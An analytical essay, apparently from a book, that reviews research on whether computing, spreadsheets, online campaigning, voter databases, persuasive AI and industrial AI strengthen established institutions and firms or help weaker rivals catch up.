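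Useful information was often simple. In one government's list of employees ranked by pay, police officers held most of the top places. A manager with such a list could justify a decision to the council or question a department head. Dutton and Kraemer found that executives who used more computer information were more likely to believe it had improved their decisions and their control over staff. Having more advanced computers made little difference. Executives' attitudes and their control over computing decisions mattered more, but explained only a small part of the variation.

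Those results depend on what executives believed. For a more direct measure, Kraemer and Dutton sent investigators to 42 cities in 1976 for *The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (1979). The investigators, usually two per city, interviewed officials, searched records and wrote a history of computing in each city. They then judged whether computing had raised, lowered or not affected the influence of each kind of official. When they disagreed, they went back to the case history.

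Kraemer and Dutton used the ratings to compare five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Who should gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | Top managers | Gained influence in about 27% of cities |
| Technocratic | Planners trained in computer analysis | Gained in about 27% |
| Old-style politics | Elected mayors and councils | Mayors gained in 19%; councils gained in 5% and lost in 20% |
| Pluralistic | All of these officials together | Many kinds of official gained, but not together |
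| Reinforcement | Whoever already controls the government | Gains tended to follow existing control |

At first sight, the percentages favor the pluralistic hypothesis, because no official gained everywhere and most gained somewhere. But the same totals could arise if managers and planners both gained in the same quarter of cities, or if managers gained in one quarter and planners in another. Kraemer and Dutton checked whether one official's gains went along with another's and found that they generally did not, so different officials gained in different cities.

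Kraemer and Dutton could better explain the pattern when they considered how each city was governed. Computing tended to help the mayor in cities with a strong elected mayor, and the manager in cities where the council appointed a professional to run the government. In large cities with independent departments, influence shifted from the top manager to the planners and departments. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that computing served the interests of the people who controlled a government, because they chose the systems it bought and the reports those systems produced.

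The shifts were mostly small. Any given kind of official routinely used the data banks, which held facts about the city's people and economy, in only about a tenth of the cities. The ratings also came from a single period. The investigators knew who was powerful in each city, which might have made it easier for them to believe that a powerful manager's computer reports were part of the reason for that power. The study compared officials with one another, so it offers little evidence on whether city governments gained power over residents.

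Kling and Kraemer (1981), in *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, addressed that question more directly by examining what more than 700 cities and counties used computers for. Computing went mostly to internal administration and established functions, especially finance and police. If governments had chosen projects mainly to help the public, one would expect many systems that delivered services directly or gave residents more choices. Kling and Kraemer note that many residents wanted efficient government and law enforcement, so these systems did serve them, but the extra choices went to top administrators.

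In 1982, James Danziger joined Dutton, Kling and Kraemer in publishing a book on the research. They called computing a "conservative technology" and recommended giving the public more say in decisions about it. If, as they argued, control over the system determines who benefits, giving weaker groups access to a computer will not help much unless they can also influence what it does.

### Amplification

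Agre (2002), in *Real-Time Politics*, proposed an "amplification model" of how technology affects institutions, as an alternative to "reinforcement", a term that can suggest nothing changes. In this model, people in an institution use a new technology to do more of what they were already trying to do, which strengthens whatever forces their combined efforts create.

Those forces can conflict. In the local governments that the Irvine researchers studied, cheaper minicomputers helped departments that wanted to run their own systems, while new information-management software encouraged central administrators who wanted to run the government as a single organization. The balance between the two groups could change.

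Agre's example from elections shows why the overall result is hard to predict. Better opinion research helps each party find the voters in the middle, which should make elections closer. It also helps a party that controls redistricting create safe seats, which makes elections less competitive. Agre thought the second effect had overwhelmed the first in most congressional districts.

The Irvine researchers expected power to stay where it was, but Agre left that open, because an arrangement that depends on several forces being weak may break when they all grow stronger. For example, a small activist group and a national lobby may both organize faster online, but that alone does not show whether the lobby's advantage grows.

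This makes the amplification account more realistic but harder to test, because whatever the result, one can usually find an earlier force that pushed in the same direction. Agre conceded that the internet has so many uses that "nobody has enough information to add them up". His account is most useful as a reminder to ask what each side was already trying to do and what had been stopping it.

### When a rival builds its own models

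*Datawars* (1987), by Kenneth Kraemer, one of the Irvine researchers, and colleagues, describes an exception to the pattern the Irvine group had found in city halls. It examines how the US federal government used computer models to make policy. Some models simulated how a change in welfare rules would affect individual households, and others forecast the whole economy. The researchers found that officials valued the models partly because an agency with a forecast had an advantage over opponents who could only say they doubted it, so the opponents wanted models too.

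Congress had already learned this in its budget disputes with the president. It had relied heavily on estimates from the president's own budget office. In 1974, after Nixon refused to spend money it had approved, Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), with its own economists and a nonpartisan director. The law that created the CBO also authorized it to obtain data directly from federal agencies.

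The CBO could then contradict a president with numbers. In 1994 Bill Clinton's administration said that its plan for universal health insurance would reduce the federal deficit by about $59 billion over six years. The CBO estimated that it would increase the deficit by $74 billion, even though Clinton's own party controlled both houses of Congress. The plan failed that year for many reasons, but the administration could not simply insist on its own figure.

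City councils were the only group in the 42 cities that lost influence more often than they gained it, and many had no staff. Congress, by comparison, was weak in analysis but strong in almost every other respect, and it closed the gap by using its money to hire analysts and its authority to demand the data. A welfare recipients' group could, in principle, have run the same household simulation, but it had no comparable budget and could not order an agency to hand over its records.

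This made two powerful institutions more equal. The CBO may also help outsiders, since it publishes most of its estimates and anyone can cite them. When rivals have their own models, each has a reason to look for bad assumptions in the other's. A city manager whose council had no analysts faced much less scrutiny.

### Spreadsheets on every desk

In the 1970s, a manager who wanted a computer forecast usually had to ask the company's data-processing department and wait. In 1979 Dan Bricklin, a business student, and Bob Frankston, a programmer, brought out VisiCalc, a spreadsheet for the Apple II personal computer that cost about $100. A user could change one number, such as a product's price, and immediately see the effect on every figure that depended on it. Lotus 1-2-3, released for the IBM PC in 1983, was faster and could also draw charts.

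Steven Levy described the effects of spreadsheets in *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, published in *Harper's* in 1984. Managers with personal computers depended less on the data-processing department, and people who could build a convincing model gained influence in meetings and negotiations. Levy also noticed that a neat printout made guesses look like facts, and that colleagues argued about the results without examining the assumptions behind them.

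With the spreadsheet, one group of specialists therefore lost power and another gained some of it. A junior manager who was good with numbers could now challenge a senior one who was not. But Levy's evidence came from interviews with people who liked using spreadsheets, and it concerned influence within firms, not competition between them.

Changes in employment fit Agrawal and colleagues' distinction between implementation skill and judgment. In 2015 the radio program *Planet Money* reported that the United States had about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980, but 600,000 more accountants. Greg Ip of *The Wall Street Journal* found in 2017 that the number of financial managers and management analysts had also grown strongly. Much of a clerk's job had been recalculating ledgers. Once recalculation took almost no work, companies asked for more of it and needed people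 to decide which calculations to run.

Spreadsheets, like chatbots in the courts, reached everyone at about the same time, so these totals can't isolate the effect of spreadsheets. Other accounting software also replaced clerks, and a growing financial industry would have needed more analysts anyway.

The best-known case of a weaker actor using a spreadsheet against stronger ones began with a graduate student's coursework. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper to support spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the result from public data. He wrote to the economists, and they sent him their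 spreadsheet.

Herndon saw that a formula had left five countries out of an average. He and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published a recalculation in April 2013 that put average growth at 2.2%. The faulty formula accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of it came from missing years of data and from the way Reinhart and Rogoff had weighted the countries. They admitted the formula error but defended their weighting, and they pointed out that growth was still lower at high levels of debt.

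Herndon had the same software as the Harvard economists, but he also needed their file, the training to recognize what was wrong with it, and professors who took him seriously. The case is famous because students so rarely correct leading economists. Students who asked for a spreadsheet and never got a reply don't appear in histories of the subject, so one success can't show how often such challenges work. By the time Herndon published, Britain and several eurozone countries had been cutting spending for about three years.

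## Comparisons of large and small election campaigns

Election campaigns allow a more systematic comparison than a few case histories. Hundreds of candidates run at the same time with access to much the same software, but they differ widely in money, experience and fame. Researchers can sometimes use vote counts to measure who gained power as well as who used the software.

### Equalization and normalization online

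In the 1990s, some political scientists thought the web would help small parties, because a website was cheap and reached voters without going through newspapers or television. Researchers call this the equalization hypothesis. In 1999, Michael Margolis and colleagues named the opposing view normalization. They argued that large parties would dominate online as they did offline, since they could pay for better websites and hire specialists to run them.

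Most tests of the two hypotheses examine which parties use a tool and how well (the supply side), while fewer examine whether voters respond (the demand side). Gibson and McAllister (2015) examined both in *Normalising or Equalising Party Competition?*, using surveys of candidates in four Australian elections from 2001 to 2010.

In 2001, 26% of candidates from the small Green party had a personal website, compared with 41% for Labor and 56% for the Liberal–National coalition. By 2010 the Greens had reached only 31%, while Labor was at 69% and the coalition at 83%. By then, a good website required a designer. The Greens kept up on social media, which was free. In 2010, 62% of their candidates used social networking sites, compared with just under half of major-party candidates, though the difference could be due to chance.

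Gibson and McAllister compared candidates' vote shares within each party, allowing for incumbency, party workers and hours of traditional campaigning. Labor candidates with a website won about 2.4 percentage points more of the vote, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. A website made almost no difference for Greens. Greens who used more social media tools won about 0.4 points more for each standard deviation of extra use. Coalition candidates who used more of these tools did worse, possibly because the candidates who tried them had little hope of winning. Self-selection could also explain the gains, since a candidate who sets up a good website may be better organized in other ways.

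Even if social media caused the Greens' gain, the gain brought them little power. Each seat in the Australian lower house has a single winner, and an extra 0.4 points rarely changes who wins. Gibson and McAllister concluded that the overall trend was toward normalization, with social media as a partial exception.

Rachel Gibson later described a cycle in her book *When the Nerds Go Marching In* (2020). Challengers experiment with a new tool while it is cheap and established politicians ignore it. Campaigns then learn to use it professionally, which raises the cost of using it well, and richer campaigns gain an advantage until another tool arrives. If she is right, a study's findings depend partly on when the researchers collected their data.

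### The same campaigns, measured differently

Belgium first allowed candidates to buy online advertising in 2019, so Gibson's cycle predicts equalization there. *The coming of age for paid digital campaigning* (Vanden Eynde, Put and Maddens, 2022) uses the official spending declarations of 1,798 candidates in that year's federal election. These declarations record what candidates paid for, so they avoid the recall errors of surveys.

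Vanden Eynde and colleagues found that the odds of spending money online were 59% lower for incumbents than for challengers, after allowing for total spending, legal spending limits and other differences. Challengers who bought digital tools also devoted a larger share of their budgets to them, an average of 16% compared with 13% for incumbents. The unadjusted figures from the declarations appear to favor normalization. Among candidates who spent anything, 89% of incumbents paid for digital campaigning, compared with 76% of challengers. But incumbents had far more money, and people who spend more tend to buy more of everything.

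This result, which Vanden Eynde and colleagues call strong support for equalization, shows that challengers were keener on digital tools, but not that they caught up. The average incumbent spent €25,618 on the campaign and the average challenger €3,789. Applying the average online shares to those budgets gives roughly €3,300 online for an incumbent and €600 for a challenger. The incumbent's spending advantage is therefore about 5.5 to 1 online, a little smaller than the 6.8 to 1 overall but still large. The declarations also don't show whether the online spending won votes.

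In Israel, too, the result depends on how parties are compared. *Normalizing or equalizing?*, a study of Facebook campaigning before the 2015 election, compares parties on six measures, including their numbers of fans, posts and comments. Dominant parties outperformed peripheral ones on all six, as the normalization hypothesis predicts. But whether a party expected to win many seats mattered more than its past. A rising new party could therefore do well on Facebook, but a small party with poor prospects could not. Popularity may also explain the result, because a party that is gaining voters will usually gain fans even if its Facebook page is poor.

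The rules of the election may matter more than the tool. *Online electoral competition in different settings* (Strandberg, 2008) compared earlier studies to see which conditions went with each finding. Researchers mostly found normalization where offline conditions, especially the electoral system, already favored major parties. They tended to find equalization where the online media environment was more favorable to small parties than the offline one. Similarly, the Irvine researchers found that the same computers strengthened the mayor in one American city hall and the manager in another.

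### Twitter and the unknown candidate

The clearest evidence for equalization concerns donations. Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2020), in *Social Media and Political Contributions*, studied 1,834 American politicians who opened Twitter accounts between 2009 and 2014 and ran for Congress. They compared each politician's weekly donations just before and just after joining. They also checked whether donations rose more in states where many people used Twitter than in states where few did, because a general burst of campaigning that happened to coincide with joining should raise donations in both.

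Opening a Twitter account raised donations by an estimated 1% to 3.1% for politicians who had never won a seat in Congress, but had a negligible effect for experienced politicians. Petrova and colleagues found no matching increase in campaign spending, television advertising or press coverage that could explain the difference.

The extra money came from new donors and went mainly to candidates who did not already have a Facebook account. This suggests that Twitter helped by making people aware of candidates. Incumbents already had press coverage for that, so Twitter gave challengers a substitute for an asset that only the stronger side had. Economic models predict equalization under this condition.

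Experienced politicians gained almost nothing, so the fundraising gap narrowed both as a ratio and in dollars. But inexperienced politicians' gain was small, and Petrova and colleagues measured donations, not votes. Members of Congress who seek reelection win about 90% of the time, so a challenger with 3% more in small donations is still very likely to lose.

### What is in a voter database

Campaigns use websites and social media to speak to voters, and voter databases to choose which voters to speak to. Some of the most useful information for choosing them is not for sale.

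An American voter database starts with the government's list of registered voters. The list shows who voted in past elections, though not for whom. Parties and data companies then add other information.

| Input | Source | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, age, past turnout | State and local election records | Almost any campaign, for a fee that varies by state |
| Party registration | The same records, in about 30 states | The same campaigns |
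| Neighborhood income and education | Census | Anyone |
| Phone numbers, consumer habits | Data companies | Anyone who can pay |
| Answers to earlier canvassers, past volunteering | Previous campaigns | The party and candidates it approves |
| Scores for support and turnout | Statistical models and new surveys | Parties and campaigns that can pay |

To produce the scores, analysts ask a few thousand voters which candidate they prefer. They then fit a statistical model that relates the answers to information in the database, such as age, neighborhood and party registration. The model estimates the chance that each voter in the state supports the candidate. A second model uses past turnout to estimate the chance that each will vote. Volunteers can then remind likely supporters to vote if they often stay home, and try to persuade regular voters whose support scores are near the middle.

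In *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), Eitan Hersh found that campaigns rely mostly on public records to identify their supporters, and that consumer data adds little. In states where voters register with a party, a campaign can identify most of its supporters from the public list. Campaigns in other states make many more mistakes about who supports them. The most valuable data is therefore often available to small campaigns too. But legislators decide which records are public, and Hersh argues that they write these rules with their own campaigns in mind.

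Parties build up contact histories over many elections. A first-time independent candidate can buy the public list but not ten years of notes on who answered the door and what they said. Like a president's private polls, this information is worth more to its owner when opponents lack it. Major parties share it with most of their own candidates, which helps newcomers inside the party and leaves outsiders further behind. A party can also withhold it from its own candidates. In 2016 the Florida Democratic Party at first refused to share its database with Tim Canova, who was challenging the party's national chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, for her seat in Congress. It granted him access after public criticism, and he lost the primary.

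In *Prototype Politics* (2016), Daniel Kreiss explains why parties are better than candidates at accumulating data and skill. A campaign shuts down after election day, but a party can maintain a database, and former staff can start companies that serve the next candidate. George W. Bush's campaign had the better data operation in 2004. The Democrats responded by building a shared national database, and by 2012 the Republicans were well behind. A party can therefore lose an accumulated advantage within eight years, at least to a rival with enough money to keep investing between elections.

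*Data-driven campaigning and democratic disruption* (2022), a study of parties in six countries by Glenn Kefford, Katharine Dommett and colleagues, found that most campaigns were much less sophisticated than popular accounts suggest and that practices differed greatly with a party's resources. Large parties could maintain their own databases and employ analysts. Smaller ones seldom had the money for that and relied more on volunteers and off-the-shelf products. Privacy law also limits what parties can do. German rules largely prevent them from building American-style files on individuals, so even large parties there often have to work with estimates for whole streets or neighborhoods.

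### How much the better data is worth

A campaign with better data can gain more votes from the same number of contacts. Suppose a reminder raises a person's chance of voting by 2 percentage points, so that contacting 1,000 people produces 20 extra voters. If 80% of the list supports the candidate, 16 of the extra votes go to her and 4 to her opponent, for a net gain of 12. On a better list, where 90% are supporters, the net gain is 16.

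The better list adds 4 votes per 1,000 contacts, or 200 votes for a campaign that reaches 50,000 people and 8 for one that reaches 2,000. If both campaigns had the list, the larger one would gain far more because it has the volunteers to contact more people.

Persuading voters is harder than getting them to turn out. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect of contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. One of the few exceptions favors rich campaigns, since contact sometimes worked when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign had invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters.

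Elaborate targeting does not seem to add much. In survey experiments published in 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues matched policy messages to each person's characteristics. This helped mainly on one of the two policies tested, and using more than one characteristic brought no further gain.

A letter that used only public records produced one of the largest effects on turnout. Before a 2006 primary in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter that listed whether they and their neighbors had voted in earlier elections and promised an updated list afterward. Turnout was 37.8% among those who received it and 29.7% among those who got no mail. Any campaign that could afford the postage could have sent the same letter, although many voters resent this kind of pressure.

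Private data gives large campaigns a small advantage. A gain of a few hundred votes can decide a close race but makes no difference to a minor candidate who is 20 points behind.

### AI in the campaign office

AI could reduce the cost of building and using a voter database. In one workflow under development, a canvasser records a voice memo after leaving a voter's house. An AI agent transcribes the memo, notes which issues came up, and drafts a text message to the voter. A small campaign could keep much better records this way, but it would still need people to knock on doors.

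So far, campaigns mostly use AI for office work. In May 2026, Katie Harbath and three other newsletter writers and consultants surveyed 68 American campaign professionals. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 87% used AI at least several times a week, but only 23% used it for voter targeting. Harbath's newsletter, *Anchor Change*, puts targeting at 22%, a difference of about one respondent, and analyzing voter data at 23%. Research, news monitoring and drafting were much more common. A third of respondents had no policy on how staff could use AI.

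With 68 volunteers, the survey is only a rough guide. People interested in AI were probably more likely to answer it, and the published results do not separate large campaigns from small ones.

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) surveyed 213 members in March 2026. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) shows that 61% of respondents at firms with more than 25 employees had enterprise or custom AI tools, compared with 14% at firms with five or fewer. Small firms were more likely to pay for individual subscriptions (76%, compared with 42% of large firms). The gap was smaller for AI agents, which 49% of respondents at large firms and 33% at small ones had at least tried.

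Almost all the consultants surveyed can obtain AI, but large firms have versions better suited to confidential data. Harbath points out that enterprise products don't train on what users enter, while consumer products often do. A small firm that puts a voter database into an ordinary chatbot account may be giving away private information, but if it avoids that risk, it loses one of the tool's more valuable uses. However, the survey covers consultants, not campaigns, and a small consulting firm may work for a rich candidate.

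### Can a small model persuade as well as a large one?

If persuasive AI required the largest models, the companies that own them and the campaigns that could afford them would have an advantage. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in experiments with 76,977 British adults. *Science* published the research that December. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with an AI model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

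Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with an extra 1.6 points of attitude change on a 100-point scale. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size and had different further training differed by 3.5 points. Further training and good instructions could therefore matter more than size.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make Llama-3.1-8B more persuasive. It is a small open-weight model that anyone can download and run on a good laptop. At each turn of the conversation, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points on average to leading commercial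 models, so it narrowed the gap between them and the small model.

The result is less equalizing than it seems, because the second model, which chose the replies, was a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. A local campaign could not easily collect that many. If someone published such a model, other campaigns could use it without repeating that work, but until then the data is a complementary asset. In addition, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached almost 12 points, so the small model had matched only an older model, not the best one.

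Other methods were available to anyone. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, although some models then made more false claims. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, so a party's detailed file on each voter may add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness.

These effects are much larger than those in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, but Hackenburg and colleagues asked about policy issues, on which people change their minds more easily than on candidates. They also paid people to take part. In a real election, a campaign has to find voters willing to discuss politics with a chatbot, and a famous candidate or a large contact list would probably help. About 40% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later, so early conversations could still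 matter on election day if voters agreed to have them.

### Underfunded candidates in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 American midterms were the first in which campaigns used AI on a large scale. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that "money-strapped campaigns" had rapidly adopted AI tools. This fits the first part of Gibson's cycle, in which candidates with few resources experiment early. The report is evidence only that campaigns used AI. A candidate who wrote a website in an hour instead of a week may have saved time without gaining votes.

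Most of the published figures concern advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 elections and that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. Most of the strategists interviewed for National Journal's *The AI arms race that could define 2028* (2026) agreed that Republicans had adopted AI earlier.

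Democrats nevertheless won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) recounts in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and might have lost more without the ads, so the result doesn't show that the ads failed. It also doesn't show whether AI helped underfunded candidates, since both parties had plenty of money. To find that out, researchers would have to compare similar candidates who did and didn't use AI, but campaigns often keep their use of it quiet. Federal spending reports capture only some of that use. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* count of only 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, but staff can use free accounts or leave the work to consultants.

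With AI, a candidate can now make a professional-looking video for almost nothing, but still has to pay television stations and websites to show it. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by mid-October, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political ads with at least $137 million spent on them, an average of more than $600,000 per ad. The project finds many of its examples through news coverage, so it probably misses cheap ads that few people saw.

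## Surveys of firms: where analytics and AI pay off

Companies report their sales, staff and equipment to government statisticians, so economists can compare thousands of firms that use a tool with others that don't. One of the largest comparisons covers predictive analytics, statistical models that forecast things like demand, output or staffing needs. For *The Power of Prediction*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) worked with the U.S. Census Bureau to add a question about predictive analytics to a survey that factories must answer by law. About 30,000 plants gave complete answers.

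### Predictive analytics in American factories

Plant managers reported how often they relied on such models in 2015 and, from memory, in 2010. Obtaining the tool was not the main obstacle, since almost three-quarters of plants already used them in 2010. Most of those plants, however, used them only once a year or once a month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues linked the answers to Census records and compared plants with the same amounts of labor, equipment, materials and energy. They compared plants only within narrow industries, which separated makers of folding cardboard boxes, for example, from makers of rigid ones. Plants that used predictive analytics sold about 2.9% more than similar plants that did not, or $918,000 more a year for a typical plant with sales of $32 million. After they also adjusted for differences in computers, education, production design and management, the advantage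 fell to 1.45%, or $464,000.

Plants vary widely around this average. The table shows the estimated gain from predictive analytics at plants with and without each of three complementary assets.

| Asset | Gain with it | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer equipment in the top tenth of plants | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of staff with a degree in the top quarter | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Production designed for a steady flow | 3.1% | 0.1% |

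None of the gains in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that predictive analytics pays off only where a plant has at least one of the three assets, but they tested each asset separately, so the plants without much computer equipment include some with highly educated staff. The evidence is weaker for computer equipment, where the difference between 4.1% and 0.8% is just short of statistically significant.

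A firm can buy computers and hire graduates more easily than it can change its production design. A continuous-flow plant makes large volumes of a few products, so its sensors record the same steps repeatedly, and past data is a good guide to the future. A job shop makes small batches to order, and one job may have little in common with the next. Switching to continuous flow would mean rebuilding much of the factory, and fewer than 0.7% of plants a year made that switch. A rich job shop could therefore gain less from the same software than a modest bottling plant. This supports the theory of complementary assets, but stronger firms don't always have more of the asset that matters.

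### Did predictive analytics cause the gains?

A well-managed plant might use forecasts and also sell more for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways.

One test uses government rules about data collection. About a quarter of plants said that regulators decided at least some of the data they collected. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, requires some paper mills and refineries to monitor their emissions continuously. Forecasting is easier once a plant has sensors and staff who can interpret the data. If regulators choose plants because of pollution or safety, and not productivity, the rules lead some plants to forecast for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the rules as what economists call an instrumental variable. They estimated that each step up in how often a plant used forecasting, such as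 from yearly to monthly, raised productivity by about 5%. The ordinary comparison had given 0.9%.

They suggest that errors in the survey answers may have made the ordinary estimate too low. Alternatively, the rules may have mainly affected plants that had been slow to use data and had the most to gain. The second explanation would be a sign of equalization, but we can't tell from the data which one is right.

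The test also assumes that the required data raises productivity only by encouraging forecasts. An example in the study casts some doubt on this. When a new chief executive at the aluminum company Alcoa insisted on safety, the company began collecting data on accidents and the machinery that caused them. It used the data to set new performance measures, linked them to managers' pay, and productivity improved. Data may therefore help a plant that makes no forecasts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for several other management practices that use data, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

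Their other test concerns timing. Plants that adopted predictive analytics between 2010 and 2015 were no more productive than non-adopters until 2014, when they pulled ahead. By 2016 they had caught up with plants that had adopted by 2010. This is good evidence that the plants did not adopt analytics because they were already more productive and could pay for it. But the gains could still have come from other improvements that a new manager made while introducing forecasting.

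Both tests concern the average effect of predictive analytics. The evidence that complementary assets explain which plants gain is weaker, because no outside rule determined which plants employed more graduates, and those plants may differ in other ways. It is most convincing for production design, which most plants chose long before they could have known whether predictive analytics would benefit them.

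### Industrial AI: early losses and later growth

AI had a much less favorable start in the same industries. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census surveys from 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, that cover technologies such as cameras that detect defects and software that learns to predict when a machine will fail. Only about 23% of plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used it for a small part of their work.

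McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of AI use. In 2021, a plant one standard deviation higher on the index was 1.3% less productive than an otherwise similar plant. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, assuming that almost none used AI in 2012. Productivity fell by about 1.9% for each standard deviation of AI use.

Between 2017 and 2021, however, firms that had used more AI grew faster. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. Economists call a dip followed by a rise a J-curve. The dip seems to come from reorganizing factories around the new technology, since plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, used more robots and cut staff.

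Another estimate in the study puts the early productivity loss at 44%. McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. Plants that didn't report this barrier used slightly more AI, by about 0.08 standard deviations, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. The estimate is so large because it scales this productivity gap up to a full standard deviation of AI use, on the assumption that the small difference in AI use caused the whole gap.

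McElheran and colleagues think the 44% estimate applies to about 3% of plants rather than to plants in general. These plants adopted AI only because they had the expertise, and they often lacked good digital data. To support the method, McElheran and colleagues show that in job shops, where managers' answers about expertise did not predict AI use, the answers did not predict productivity either. But the estimate is fragile because it would shrink in proportion to any part of the 6% gap that had another cause. Nearly nine-tenths of managers, including many who said AI cost too much, did not name lack of expertise as a barrier, so not naming it is weak evidence that they had the expertise.

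### Why young firms did better

A firm's age made a large difference. The figures below apply the study's estimates to firms of three ages, each with AI use one standard deviation higher than that of an otherwise similar firm.

| Age of firm | Effect on productivity, 2012–2017 | Effect on sales growth, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.9 percentage points |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.4 percentage points |
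| 50 years | −4.0% | −0.2 percentage points |

The young firm avoids the dip, while the oldest firm has still not benefited by 2021. A likely reason, McElheran and colleagues found, is that when plants more than 25 years old adopted AI, they tended to abandon practices that had worked well, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The economists estimate that this accounts for about half of the productivity loss at old plants.

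McElheran and colleagues conclude that industrial AI does not favor incumbents, at least in American manufacturing. Established firms' experience in these factories suited an older way of working, which AI disrupted, and young firms had less to lose. This conflicts with a simple argument for reinforcement, which holds that established firms win because they already have the experience and routines that make a new tool useful. The JPMorganChase Institute's figures for small businesses fit the conclusion by McElheran and colleagues, since firms eight years old or more gained nothing from regular use of AI.

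Young firms are not always weak, though. Firms that planned to expand into new markets suffered smaller early losses, and a startup with that plan may have rich investors. Large companies also had an advantage. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI were about 40% more productive if their company used it elsewhere. The size of this estimate is as doubtful as that of the 44% loss, because both rely on the same question about expertise, but only companies with more than one plant can receive any such benefit.

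The growth figures also include only firms that survived until 2021. Young firms close more often than old ones, and if the cost of adopting AI drove some of them out of business, the figures overstate the benefit of adopting it.

### AI investment and the growth of large firms

Among publicly traded companies, larger ones seem to benefit more from AI. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used résumés and job advertisements to estimate the share of each American company's employees with AI skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment between 2010 and 2018 was associated with 19.5% more sales growth and 18.1% more employment growth. The relationship was much stronger among already large companies, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

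Babina and colleagues found no increase in sales per worker. The companies grew by developing new products, as their patents and trademarks show, and needed more staff to make and sell them.

The growth appeared two to three years after the investment, with no sign of it beforehand. To strengthen the case that AI caused it, Babina and colleagues looked at where companies had recruited before 2010. Some had long hired from universities strong in AI research, which later produced many AI graduates, so these companies had easier access to scarce staff. They went on to invest more in AI and grow faster.

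This result is compatible with the factory data, because a company's size doesn't determine its age. Even a small listed company is big compared with most manufacturers, so Babina and colleagues can say little about a workshop with ten employees. They also mainly measured investment in specialist staff, which is closer to building AI than to subscribing to a chatbot. They attribute large companies' advantage to having more of the data that AI needs. This is plausible, but large companies also have more cash and more customers for a new product.

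A company can grow without gaining power over its rivals, so it matters how AI affects companies that do not adopt it as well as those that do. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, provide one of the few estimates for both groups. In a sample of 2,600 listed American companies with patents from 2011 to 2021, they estimate that AI raised productivity by 8.9% at adopters and lowered it by 0.7% at non-adopters. If both estimates are right, AI widened the gap by helping adopters and hurting non-adopters. However, Babina and colleagues found no effect on productivity, so the size of the gain remains unsettled.

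### The internet and local wages

*The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) found that advanced business use of the internet was associated with substantial wage growth in only 6% of American counties. These counties were already rich, populous and well educated, and had many firms in industries that rely on information technology. Many people had expected the internet to help poor and remote places, because firms there could now reach distant customers cheaply.

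An earlier version of the study, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009), used data on almost 87,000 private workplaces with more than 100 employees. A workplace counted as an advanced user of the internet if it had invested in at least two applications such as online purchasing or technical support. Between 1995 and 2000, wages rose by an average of 28.6% in the 163 counties with all four advantages and by 20.5% elsewhere. Advanced internet use accounted for about 6.5 percentage points of the growth in the 163 counties and 0.2 points in the rest. The favored counties were already richer, so the wage gap widened both as a ratio and in dollars.

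Email and web browsing, which almost every large workplace had by 2000, showed no relationship with wage growth. An educated workforce was not enough on its own either, since the large gains appeared where several advantages were present at once.

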